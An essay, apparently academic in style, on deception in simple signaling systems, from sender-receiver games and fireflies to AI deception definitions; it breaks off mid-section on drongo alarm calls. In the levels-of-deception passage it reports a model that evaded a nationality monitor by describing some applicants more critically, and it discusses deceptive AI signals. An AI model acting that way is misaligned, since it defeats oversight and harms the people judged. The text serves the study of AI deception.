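# Deception in non-linguistic signaling systems and its implications for AI

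## Signals, receivers and channels

A signaling system has a sender, which produces something observable, and a receiver, which acts on what it observes. Neither needs language or a mind. Bacteria coordinate through signals, fireflies flash, a robot can switch on a lamp, and a pricing program outputs a number. Biologists, philosophers and game theorists study such systems with the same small family of models, and many of them call a signal deceptive even when nobody intends to deceive. They mean, roughly, that the sender benefits from a signal that leaves the receiver with a less accurate picture of the world. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give fireflies and butterflies as examples of species that are too simple to plan a deception but have evolved to mislead predators or prey.

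Can a system whose only output is a light, a movement or a number come to mislead those who act on it? This matters in practice for artificial intelligence because many AI systems output only scores, classifications, prices or motor commands. Some safety proposals also deliberately restrict an AI system's output, sometimes to a few permitted answers, in the hope that limiting what the system can send will limit the harm it can do.

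### The sender-receiver game

The standard model of signaling comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1969). Skyrms (2008) describes one round of it in *Signals*. Chance determines a state, the fact about the world that the receiver would like to know. The sender observes the state and produces one of its available signals. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and takes an action. The state and the action together set each party's payoff.

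*Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts that David Lewis designed his signaling model with people in mind and assumed common interest, common knowledge and rational choice. One case that fits is the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston signaling to Paul Revere, since both wanted to defeat the British army and agreed on what to do about each route it might take. Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, which lets the model cover bacteria and circuits too.

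Suppose a lookout and a forager share a field, and a hawk is near on half of all occasions. The lookout can see the hawk and has a lamp that flashes blue or green. The forager sees the lamp but not the sky, and either hides or goes on feeding. For now the two have the same interests (the lookout might be a close relative), so the payoffs are as follows, with the lookout's first:

| | Forager hides | Forager feeds |
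|---|---|---|
| Hawk near | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| No hawk | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy for the lookout assigns a flash to each state, and a strategy for the forager assigns an action to each flash. With two states, two flashes and two actions, each party has four strategies, including those that ignore the state or the flash, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs work perfectly. In one, the lookout flashes blue for a hawk and green for a clear sky, and the forager hides at blue and feeds at green. The other is the same with the colors swapped. Under either code both parties earn 1 every time, whereas a forager with no lamp to watch can only guess, and both then average 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, gives the same arithmetic for artificial agents that learn to use a two-symbol channel.

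Blue has no natural connection to hawks. Swapping the colors in both strategies leaves every payoff the same, so whatever meaning a flash has must come from the history of its use.

### How reinforcement gives a flash a meaning

The two parties can arrive at a code without conferring, even if they learn in a very simple way. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyzed a learner made of urns and colored balls. In the hawk example, the lookout has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one blue ball and one green ball. The forager has one urn for each color of flash, and each starts with one "hide" ball and one "feed" ball. To choose an action, each party draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or flash it observes, then puts the ball back. If the round succeeds, each party adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, and if it fails, the urns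 stay the same.

Suppose that in the first round a hawk is near, the lookout draws blue and the forager draws "hide". Each adds a matching ball. The next time a hawk comes, the lookout flashes blue with probability 2/3, and the forager hides at a blue flash with probability 2/3. Their chance of success with a hawk near has risen from 1/2 to 11/18. With no hawk it has fallen from 1/2 to 5/12, because the lookout still flashes blue half the time and the forager now tends to hide at blue. But green flashes now account for three in five clear-sky successes, so the success with the hawk has also made green more likely than blue to be reinforced as the signal for clear skies.

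Argiento and colleagues proved that this drift wins. The quantity they followed is

Q = (hawk-blue × clear-green) − (hawk-green × clear-blue),

where each term is the share of the lookout's balls that are of that color and in that urn. Q is zero exactly when the lookout's two urns hold the same mix of colors, in which case the flash carries no information about the hawk. A positive Q leans toward one code and a negative Q toward the other. The expected change in the urns always pushes Q further in the direction in which it already leans, so the uninformative states are unstable, and the randomness of the draws is enough to dislodge the process from them. With probability 1 the share of successful rounds approaches 100 percent. If the urns start out equal, each of the two codes emerges half the time.

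The blue signal has only a minimal meaning, but the receiver can act on it. Blue is associated with hawks and with hiding because the draws that happened to succeed became more frequent, without either party ever representing a plan, a code or the other party.

### Optimizing processes

Adding a ball after each success is an example of an optimizing process, which is any process that makes successful behavior more common. Natural selection does this through differences in reproduction. In artificial evolution, an engineer scores a population of robot controllers or programs, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the process. Training by reward adjusts a single program so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. In each case, the consequences of behavior reshape the rules that govern later behavior (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017, *Content in Simple Signalling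 Systems*).

The likeness can be made exact in places. The usual model of selection is the replicator equation, which Skyrms writes as

dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U],

where p(A) is the share of the population that follows strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to that strategy and U is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that do better than average spread. If 60 percent of foragers hide at blue and the other 40 percent hide at green, a lookout that flashes blue for hawks earns 0.6 on average and a lookout with the opposite rule earns 0.4. Starting from an even split, the first kind of lookout gains ground at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.05 per unit of time. That in turn favors the foragers that hide at blue.

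Garrido-Merchán restates a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin about a learning rule in which an agent raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the reward. As the size of each adjustment shrinks toward zero, the agent's probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. The same equation therefore describes both a large population of animals with fixed habits and a single program adjusting its probabilities. Each ball in an urn also resembles an individual that reproduces after a success, and *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* notes how close urn learning is to evolution in a small, growing population.

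The match is imperfect for some methods. Some learners keep trying inferior actions at a steady rate, which adds a term to their equation that works like mutation. But the pressure still acts in the same direction. If a flash benefits the sender, the process makes that flash more common, whether it informs or misleads the receiver.

### Signals and cues

Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, uses a definition developed by evolutionary biologists: a signal is an act or structure that affects the behavior of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the receiver's response also evolved. Receivers also learn from cues, which affect their behavior but did not evolve because of that effect. For example, a predator's height may frighten an animal into fleeing, and the animal may have evolved to attend to height, but predators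 did not evolve to be tall because of this effect. A push is not a signal either, because the pusher may have evolved to push, but the animal that falls over has not evolved to respond.

The definition has to be looser for machines, because training can take the place of evolution, and a person who acts on a program's output has seldom evolved or trained to respond to that output in particular. A workable version keeps only the part about the sender. An output is a signal if selection or training favored it because of its effect on a receiver, excluding effects of physical force. It is a cue if a receiver can learn from it even though no such process shaped it to inform. The lookout's blue flash is a signal, but if the lookout also crouches whenever it sees a hawk, simply to protect itself, the crouch is a cue. An attentive forager could learn of the hawk from the crouch, without the lamp.

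Cues can turn into signals. Smit describes the standard account of how dogs came to bare their teeth as a threat. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so bared teeth were at first a cue to an attack, and animals that noticed could flee or threaten back in time. Because these reactions affected the dog baring its teeth, selection could then act on the display itself, which became a threat that dogs now use in contests. The same step matters for any output that people begin to rely on, because a cue can come under pressure to mislead only once its effect on receivers feeds back into selection or training.

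### Channel width

The width of a channel is the number of different signals the sender can produce, usually counted in bits. A channel with *n* signals is log₂ *n* bits wide, so two signals make one bit, four make two, and a score with 256 possible values makes eight. Silence counts as a signal if the receiver can react to it, so a single alarm call that an animal either gives or does not give is a one-bit channel.

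The channel capacity a task needs depends on how many states call for different actions. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the sender-receiver game as a communication channel in the engineering sense and analyzes a case with three equally likely states, each with its own correct action. For the receiver to be right every time, the channel must carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the channel is closed, the receiver can do no better than always take the same action, which is right a third of the time. A one-bit channel allows two signals, and Skyrms shows that with two signals the receiver can be right at most two-thirds of the time. One way to achieve this is for the sender to use one signal for the first state and the other for the remaining two, leaving the receiver to guess between them. In simulations, simple learners reliably found such arrangements.

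A channel's width sets only the maximum information a signal can convey. A lookout that flashes at random has a one-bit channel, but its flashes carry no information about whether a hawk is present. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the states. In the working code, a blue flash raises the probability of a hawk from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit in favor of "hawk". With a less reliable lookout, the flash might raise it only to 3/4, which is about 0.58 bits. This measure does not depend on whether the probabilities have moved toward the truth on a given occasion.

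### Equilibrium and conflict of interest

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither sender nor receiver can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Both hawk codes are equilibria. So is what game theorists call babbling, in which the lookout flashes at random and the forager ignores the lamp. The lookout gains nothing by making its flashes informative, because the forager ignores them, and the forager gains nothing by paying attention, because the flashes are random.

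Babbling is unstable in the hawk example, as the urns showed, but that depends on hawks being present exactly half the time. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, considers what happens when one state is much more common. Suppose hawks are present only 10 percent of the time. A forager that always feeds is right 90 percent of the time without looking at the lamp. If most lookouts still flash at random, a forager that heeds the lamp is right only half the time, so the first foragers to heed it do badly and signaling may never evolve. A little random mutation prevents this problem as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. These figures assume that all mistakes are equally harmful. Overlooking a hawk is far worse than missing a meal, so signaling about rare predators can still evolve. Even with equally likely states, nearly 5 percent of simulated populations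 with three states, three signals and three actions ended up in an equilibrium where one signal covered two states.

All of these failures arise between parties with the same interests. They leave the receiver with less information than it could have had, and no one benefits.

Now change a single number. When there is no hawk and the forager hides anyway, let the lookout earn 2 instead of 0, because it has the food to itself. Fallis and Lewis mention real animals that give alarm calls with no predator in sight and so frighten off competitors for food or mates. The forager's payoffs stay exactly as they were:

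| | Forager hides | Forager feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk near | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| No hawk | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lookout and the forager still agree about what the forager should do when a hawk is near. When the sky is clear, the lookout does best if the forager hides, but the forager does best if it feeds. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that sender and receiver do best under different responses to the same state. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a range from full agreement, through partial conflict like this one, to games in which whatever one party gains the other loses.

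Suppose a pair already uses blue to signal a hawk, and a hawk again appears on half of all occasions. If the lookout starts to flash blue every time and the forager keeps hiding at blue, the lookout's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the forager's drops from 1 to 0.5. The lookout gains by changing alone, so the code is no longer an equilibrium, and any process that rewards the lookout will move it toward flashing blue when there is no hawk. The forager now does no better by watching the lamp than by guessing.

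## What makes a signal deceptive when nothing is intended

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. By this definition, the lookout that flashes blue under a clear sky does not deceive the forager that hides, because the lookout intends nothing and the forager may believe nothing. Fireflies and butterflies could not deceive either. Fallis and Lewis add that the definition is too narrow even for people. A large bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

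Intention was useful in the old definition because it separated deception from accident. A stopped clock gives people false beliefs about the time, but people don't call it deceptive. A definition without intention needs another way to separate the two, and most researchers on animal deception use benefit to the sender. A misleading signal that benefits its sender tends to spread, so the repeated errors it causes in receivers are not accidental.

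For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it, or raises the probability of some other state. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". The probabilities can be the frequencies with which states accompany signals, rather than anyone's beliefs.

In the hawk game where the lookout gains from false alarms, a hawk is near half the time. If the lookout flashes blue for every hawk and on half of the clear occasions, then out of every 100 occasions, 50 blue flashes come with a hawk and 25 without. A blue flash therefore raises the probability of a hawk from 1/2 to 2/3, which is misleading when the sky is clear. The forager then hides and earns 0, when it would have earned 1 if it had known the sky was clear, and the lookout earns 2 instead of 1.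 All of Skyrms's conditions hold. If the lookout flashed blue every time, the flash would carry neither information nor misinformation, so false flashes mislead only while green flashes still mark some of the clear skies.

### The three cups

Fallis and Lewis accept the outline of this definition but think Skyrms got two details wrong. One is his test for misinformation, which they challenge with the example of a street performer who hides a ball under the second of three cups. A passer-by lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the passer-by's probabilities for the three cups move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Seeing the empty cup counts as misinformation on Skyrms's test because it raised the probability of a false state, that the ball is under the first cup, from 1/3 to 1/2. Yet the passer-by has ruled out a false possibility and learned nothing untrue.

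The test also gives strange results when clues arrive in sequence. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and a clue moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A second clue then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each clue raises the probability of one false state, so Skyrms would have to call both misleading. But together they raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the probability of both false ones.

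Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers measure inaccuracy in several ways. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counting the truth as 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. The logarithmic rule takes the negative logarithm of the true state's probability. Lower scores are better on both. With the ball under the second cup, lifting the empty third cup improves the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.50 and the logarithmic score from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. With only two states, as in the hawk game, the correction changes nothing, because the true state can lose probability only if the false one gains it.

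### Benefit that explains persistence

The other detail is what it means for the sender to benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have earned from a receiver that knew the true state. Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal can pass this test and still be an accident. They imagine a simple species in which females signal to males before mating. A female is either terrestrial or amphibious, and the male chooses where to mate. The female's payoff comes first:

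| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females are equally common, and there are three signals, A, B and C. Terrestrial females send A three-quarters of the time and C otherwise. Amphibious females send A and B three-eighths of the time each, and C otherwise. A male that receives A is facing a terrestrial female with probability 2/3, so his best choice is dry land. When an amphibious female sends A, then, the probability the male should assign to her true type falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She earns 4 and he earns 0. If he had known her type, he would have gone to the water, and she would have earned 0 and he would have earned 10.

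This satisfies Skyrms's conditions, but the amphibious female would have done better with signal C, which would have earned her 12 by bringing the male to the beach without misleading him. Her average payoff over the three signals is 4.5, more than the 4 she gets from A, so under the replicator equation A becomes rarer among amphibious females. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the sender's benefit has to explain why the misleading signal persists. It does so if the signal is part of an equilibrium or if the optimizing process is making the signal more common.

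They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose. People tell white lies for the good of the listener, and a loss to the receiver does not explain why a sender keeps sending the signal. The resulting definition has two parts. A misleading signal leaves the receiver's probabilities less accurate than before. Functional deception is a misleading signal that persists because misleading the receiver benefits the sender.

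### A misleading signal at equilibrium

One might expect evolution to remove functional deception in the end, because receivers adapt. Fallis and Lewis use another game, which they call Game 1 and take from Skyrms, to argue that a misleading signal can survive even when the receiver responds as well as possible. There are now three equally common types of female, and purely aquatic females can mate only in the water:

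| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach. Males would rather meet terrestrial females on dry land and amphibious females in the water, but will settle for the beach if they can't tell which type a female is.

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal and aquatic females use a different one. A male that receives the shared signal assigns a probability of 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic, so he goes to the beach. This is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because the female earns 10 instead of 2 and the male earns 8 instead of 10. But the probabilities have changed exactly as they did with the cups, and the male knows more than he did before, although the female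 has withheld which of the two types she is.

In the other equilibrium there are three signals, X, Y and Z. Terrestrial females send X with probability 7/9 and Y with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send Z. When an amphibious female sends X, the male's probabilities for terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). He correctly rules out the aquatic type, but the probability of her true type drops from 1/3 to 2/9, and his probabilities are less accurate overall. The Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 1.21 and the logarithmic score from 1.58 to 2.17 bits.

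The male can't do better than the beach, which earns him 8 for certain. Dry land would earn him 10 with probability 7/9, or about 7.8 on average. The females earn 10, the most the game offers, whatever their type. The misleading signal is therefore part of an equilibrium.

Game 1 is good evidence that misleading signals can persist, but it doesn't show any selection pressure toward them. Males go to the beach after either signal, so the misleading one changes their probabilities but not their behavior. An amphibious female earns 10 whether she sends X or Y, and females that shared one signal would also earn 10. Fallis and Lewis concede that selection neither raises nor lowers the frequency of X among amphibious females, but reply that a large family of equilibria in this game involves misleading signals. The pressure is easier to see away from equilibrium, as in the hawk game or in another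 of their games where females have fewer signals than types.

### The *Photuris* flash

Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* are a harder case for these definitions. A male of another genus, *Photinus*, flashes as he flies and waits for a female of his species to flash back from the vegetation. *Photuris* females copy her answer and eat the male if he comes. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) reviews the field work of the entomologist James Lloyd, who followed 199 *Photinus* males over a total of 10.9 miles. The males produced 7,988 flash patterns and were answered by two females of their own species and eleven *Photuris* females.

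If those thirteen answers are typical, about 85 percent of answering flashes come from a predator and 15 percent from a mate. But *Photuris* females catch the male in only 10 to 15 percent of their attempts, so an answer leads to a male's death roughly 8 to 13 percent of the time. Thirteen answers are far too few for exact rates, but these odds may explain why males keep approaching, especially since a male needs more than seven nights on average to find a mate.

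Both predator and prey have adapted. A *Photuris* female may move down her stem as the male approaches and answer less often and more dimly, which makes the deception harder to detect. Females of one species can imitate the answers of four kinds of prey. Males of *Photinus macdermotti* usually land a few centimeters from an answering light and walk the rest of the way, signaling at irregular intervals. Rival males insert flashes into each other's patterns, apparently imitating the predator, and *Photuris* females insert flashes that resemble a rival male's.

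Zack Davis gives a simplified numerical version in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. A male enters a new patch of forest, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. As long as only mates flash, a flash makes a mate certain. When the first predator copies the flash, it lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there. She gets a meal, and her descendants inherit the habit. Every account of functional deception would count this as a case.

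Now suppose that every predator flashes and the males have adapted their responses to the new odds. A flash rules out the empty patch without changing the ratio of mates to predators, so the probabilities become 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. When the sender is a predator, the flash has doubled the probability of the true state. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash, which was misleading when the mimicry began, now has the same effect as the empty cup. They therefore count it as neither misleading nor deceptive, though they grant that it is sneaky.

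Many biologists would object to that, as do Skyrms and Barrett (2019) in *Propositional content in signals*, where they distinguish the information in a signal from its content. The information is whatever the signal correlates with, which for the flash is "a receptive female or a hungry predator". If that were also the content, no signal could be false, and the boy who cried wolf would have truthfully signaled that a wolf was near or he was bored. They propose to read the content from the situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. In their firefly game, the sender is a *Photinus* or a *Photuris* female, and either may be interested in the male or not. Only the receptive *Photinus* female wants what the male wants. Her use of the flash gives it the content "receptive *Photinus* female", which is false whenever a predator flashes.

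This matches how people talk about counterfeit handbags and false alarms. The drawback is that whether a signal counts as deceptive no longer depends on what happens to the receiver. Even a male with perfectly calibrated responses receives a false signal. The proposal also needs some context of common interest to determine a signal's content, and Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that it gives no account of meaning where none exists.

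Readers who commented on Davis's essay objected to the "no" for a different reason. One pointed out that when no mate is there, the flash still moves the probability of a mate the wrong way, from 1/3 to 2/3. The adapted male's probabilities therefore become less accurate if the only states are "mate" and "no mate", but more accurate if the states are "mate", "predator" and "empty patch". Whether the signal counts as misleading depends on how finely one divides the states. Three states seems right for the firefly, since a male loses little by visiting an empty patch but a predator may kill him. Still, someone has to make that choice before calculating accuracy.

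The same commenter described a search for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of the witnesses are helpful, and the rest want the search to fail. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness points south. A well-calibrated searcher then gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and heads directly away from the object, but the probability of the true state has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. The two measures of accuracy disagree, since the logarithmic score improves from 2 bits to 1.58 while the Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis could leave the choice of measure open because their examples did not depend on it, but in this case the choice determines whether the witness misled the searcher.

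Davis is less interested in the word "deceptive" than in an asymmetry between the two kinds of firefly. The predator's use of the flash depends on the mate's use of it, but the mate's use doesn't depend on the predator's. He compares deception to a hole, which can't exist without something around it. That dependence remains after the males adapt, and so does the predator's interest in keeping the two flashes alike. By the accuracy test, the flash then counts as withholding, because a male can learn from it that another firefly is there but not which kind, and he may still approach a predator. Since each side keeps adapting, there may also be long periods when the mimics are ahead of the males and the flash is misleading in the strict sense.

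### Undermining, misuse and better alternatives

Godfrey-Smith, in a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, suggested a definition that captures this kind of dependence. Some uses of a signal help maintain the arrangement between sender and receiver, and a use is deceptive if it would undermine that arrangement by becoming more common. For example, if hawks are near on a quarter of occasions, a forager that hides when the lamp shows blue does well as long as the lookout gives false alarms on fewer than a third of the clear occasions. Above that rate, the forager should ignore the lamp. The *Photuris* flash is also deceptive by this definition, because if there were enough predators, males would do better to stay away from every answering light.

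Fallis and Lewis use Game 1 to argue against this definition. Even if amphibious females always sent the misleading signal X, a male that received it would still do best on the beach, so the misleading use would not undermine the signal. When the same females send Y, it raises the probability of their true type from 1/3 to 7/9. Yet if they sent Y more than 8/9 of the time, males that received it would switch to the water. The definition therefore counts Y as deceptive, although it is honest, and does not count X, which is misleading. Martínez has also argued that deceptive signals can be frequent without destroying communication.

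McWhirter (2016) compares the individual sender with the population. A receiver that can't tell senders apart has to respond to the average sender. Deception occurs when a sender benefits from using a signal differently from the average, and that use makes the receiver underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. If nine of ten lookouts flash blue only for hawks and the tenth flashes blue only under clear skies, the tenth is misusing the signal. If all flashing females count as a single population, the *Photuris* female remains a deceiver after the males adapt, because her flashes always come from a predator, while the average sender's do so only a third of the time in Davis's example.

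The main difficulty is that a sender can misuse a signal only by using it differently from other senders. When every female in Game 1 follows the same mixed strategy, none of them misuses a signal, though some of the signals mislead. Fallis and Lewis also describe a sender whose misuse leaves the receiver better informed. In the population's normal use, the signal raises the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/5. This sender uses the signal more precisely than the others do, but the receiver doesn't know who sent it and so still arrives at 2/5.

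The economist Joel Sobel asks what else the sender could have sent. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), a message *m* is deceptive if some other available message *n* would have left the receiver closer to the truth, in the following sense:

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*.

Here *p* is less than 1, the beliefs after *n* give the true state some probability, and *ρ* is a set of beliefs that gives it none. The beliefs after *m* are therefore those after *n* mixed with false ones. The lookout that gives false alarms on half of the clear occasions is an example. When the sky is clear, blue leaves the forager with probabilities of 2/3 for a hawk and 1/3 for no hawk, whereas green would have made it certain of a clear sky. The blue beliefs are a mixture of one part green beliefs and two parts certainty about a hawk, so blue is deceptive. The forager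 need not reason badly for this to happen, and Sobel shows that such messages occur in equilibrium. The *Photuris* female would also count as a deceiver if she could have sent a flash that identified her as *Photuris*.

One objection to Sobel's definition is that it makes too many signals deceptive. A seller who reveals two of a product's three faults leaves the buyer better informed, but still counts as a deceiver if full disclosure was possible. Sobel accepts this and argues against using the receiver's earlier beliefs as the baseline. With that baseline, a message could count as deceptive even if the receiver would have formed the same beliefs after any other message, and a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. He also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission treats some omissions as deceptive. Sobel's standard is sensible for a regulator, who can demand disclosure, but less useful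 for finding out whether a signal did harm that silence would not have done.

### Lying, error and withholding

In Sobel's terms, a message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false, whatever the receiver concludes from it. An inflated letter of recommendation is therefore a lie even if every reader discounts it and no one is deceived. A person can also deceive with true statements. A lamp or a posture can lie only if it has an accepted meaning, which would have to come from the history of its use, much as Skyrms and Barrett suggest. But it can mislead without an accepted meaning, as long as the receiver's probabilities shift with the signal.

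An error can mislead as badly as a deception. If the lookout mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and flashes blue, the forager goes hungry and may be no better off than if the lookout had cheated. The two differ in whether selection or learning favors them. In a game of common interest, the lookout gains nothing from the mistake, so it will tend to become rarer. But in the game where false alarms secure the food, the lookout benefits from the same mistake, and one that began by confusing pigeons with hawks may come to flash at pigeons increasingly often. An error can then become functional deception even if nothing about the sender changes except how often it flashes.

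Withholding leaves the receiver uninformed without making its probabilities less accurate. The lookout withholds if it keeps the lamp dark whether or not a hawk is near, and so do the females in Game 1 that share a signal. But silence can also mislead. If a forager has learned that a dark lamp means a clear sky, keeping the lamp dark when a hawk is near lowers the forager's probability that one is there, which misleads it just as a false flash would.

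### Levels of deception

Functional definitions are deliberately silent about the mechanism inside the sender. Robert Mitchell, who studied deception in animals, addressed that separately. His 1986 definition, which El-Hani and colleagues adapt for fireflies, needs only a receiver that responds to a sign as if something were the case, a sender that benefits from the response, and the fact that it isn't the case. His levels of deception then describe how the sender produces the sign. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply the levels to AI systems:

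| Level | How the sender produces the signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | It has a fixed appearance and can't stop misleading | A stick insect |
| Conditioned, innate | An inborn response to a situation | An opossum playing dead |
| Conditioned, learned | A response that earlier rewards reinforced | A dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden |
| Tactical | An act chosen for its effect on another's state of mind | A poker player's bluff |

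Smith and colleagues merge the two conditioned levels, because the difference between inborn and learned behavior has no clear counterpart in a trained model. *Photuris* would fall somewhere in the middle of the table. A female answers different prey with different flashes and may change the timing of her answer if a male hesitates, but El-Hani and colleagues attribute these abilities to natural selection over thousands or millions of generations.

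The levels are hard to tell apart from outside. To find out whether the dog understands anything about what its owner believes, one would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly skeptical. A dog that keeps whining anyway is probably repeating a trick that used to work. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem for a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavored groups more critically, which got past the monitor. The monitor fails whether the model planned this or training reinforced a habit of harsher wording, but Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

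### Definitions in AI research

AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of deception, and some do not define it at all. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 percent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. Researchers who do define deception disagree mainly about whether it requires intention.

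The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, November 2025) takes its definition from the study of animal signals. A system's signal is deceptive if the receiver's action brings the system an actual or potential benefit, the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the system's own. To exclude lucky mistakes, such as an invented reference that happens to please a user, Chen and colleagues look for a signal that becomes more likely as its benefit rises, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver does. These criteria serve much the same purpose as Fallis and Lewis's requirement that the benefit explain why the signal persists.

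The condition about belief fits less well with the rest. Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about mental states, yet they compare the receiver's belief with the system's, and they allow that the receiver's belief may be true. A robot with a single lamp has no beliefs in any ordinary sense, so one has to replace its "belief" with the state its sensors registered. The condition then comes close to requiring that the receiver be wrong about the world.

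Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues keep intention but define it without reference to a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition that one can apply to an AI system by observing its behavior. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows how a definition of this type works in a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees the move and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 if the opponent does not attack. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

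In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender therefore earns 2, where an honest retreat would have earned it 1. Sahbane and colleagues apply three tests:

- **Intention.** The defender intends an outcome if it would willingly switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed. If the opponent could never attack, a weak defender would retreat and earn 3. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
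- **False belief.** The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have acted differently had it seen weakness. It therefore believes, falsely, that the defender is strong.
- **The sender's own belief.** The weak defender does not believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold, so a weak defender deceives its opponent under Sahbane and colleagues' definition. Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test gives the opposite result. Strong and weak defenders both defend, so seeing a defense leaves the opponent's probability that the defender is strong at 0.9. The opponent was already wrong about the weak defender before the signal, and the signal did not make its belief less accurate. Sobel's definition gives the same result as Sahbane and colleagues', as long as a retreat would have revealed the weakness.

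The two approaches are otherwise more similar than the word "intention" suggests. Sahbane and colleagues count something as an agent if it would adapt its policy to a change in how its actions affect the world. A lamp controller that no longer learns would keep flashing even if the flash stopped working. The same controller would adapt if its training continued, and a population of fireflies would adapt over generations. A very simple sender, considered together with the training or evolution that shaped it, might therefore pass a behavioral test of intention, although nothing inside the sender represents a receiver or a plan.

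## How animals mislead with a few simple signals

Most known cases of animal deception depend on a response that usually benefits the receiver. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper described the pattern in a 2003 passage quoted in *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019). A sender gives the same signal in several situations, and receivers always respond in the same way, but in one of those situations the response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In the hawk game, the forager hides when it sees a blue flash because hiding often saves its life. The lookout can therefore flash blue now and then to get the food.

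A receiver that ignored a signal altogether could not be fooled by it, but would also lose the benefit of honest signals. That loss differs greatly between species and largely determines how much deception receivers tolerate.

### False alarms by drongos

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers. When it sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and the animals around it flee to cover. With a drongo on watch, they can spend less time looking out for predators and so find more food. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give an alarm call with no predator in sight and take what the animal leaves behind.

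Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, followed 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food makes up 23 percent of the drongos' diet by weight. Their false alarms include 51 types of call, 6 of their own and 45 imitated from other species. Each bird has between 9 and 32 types, averaging 17.

All of these calls serve to make the target flee, so it isn't obvious why a thief needs more than one. Flower and colleagues gave babblers a piece of food, played them recordings, and timed how long each bird took to start feeding again. In one experiment, 20 babblers heard a drongo's territorial call, a drongo's own alarm, and drongo imitations of a starling's alarm and a babbler's alarm. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm.

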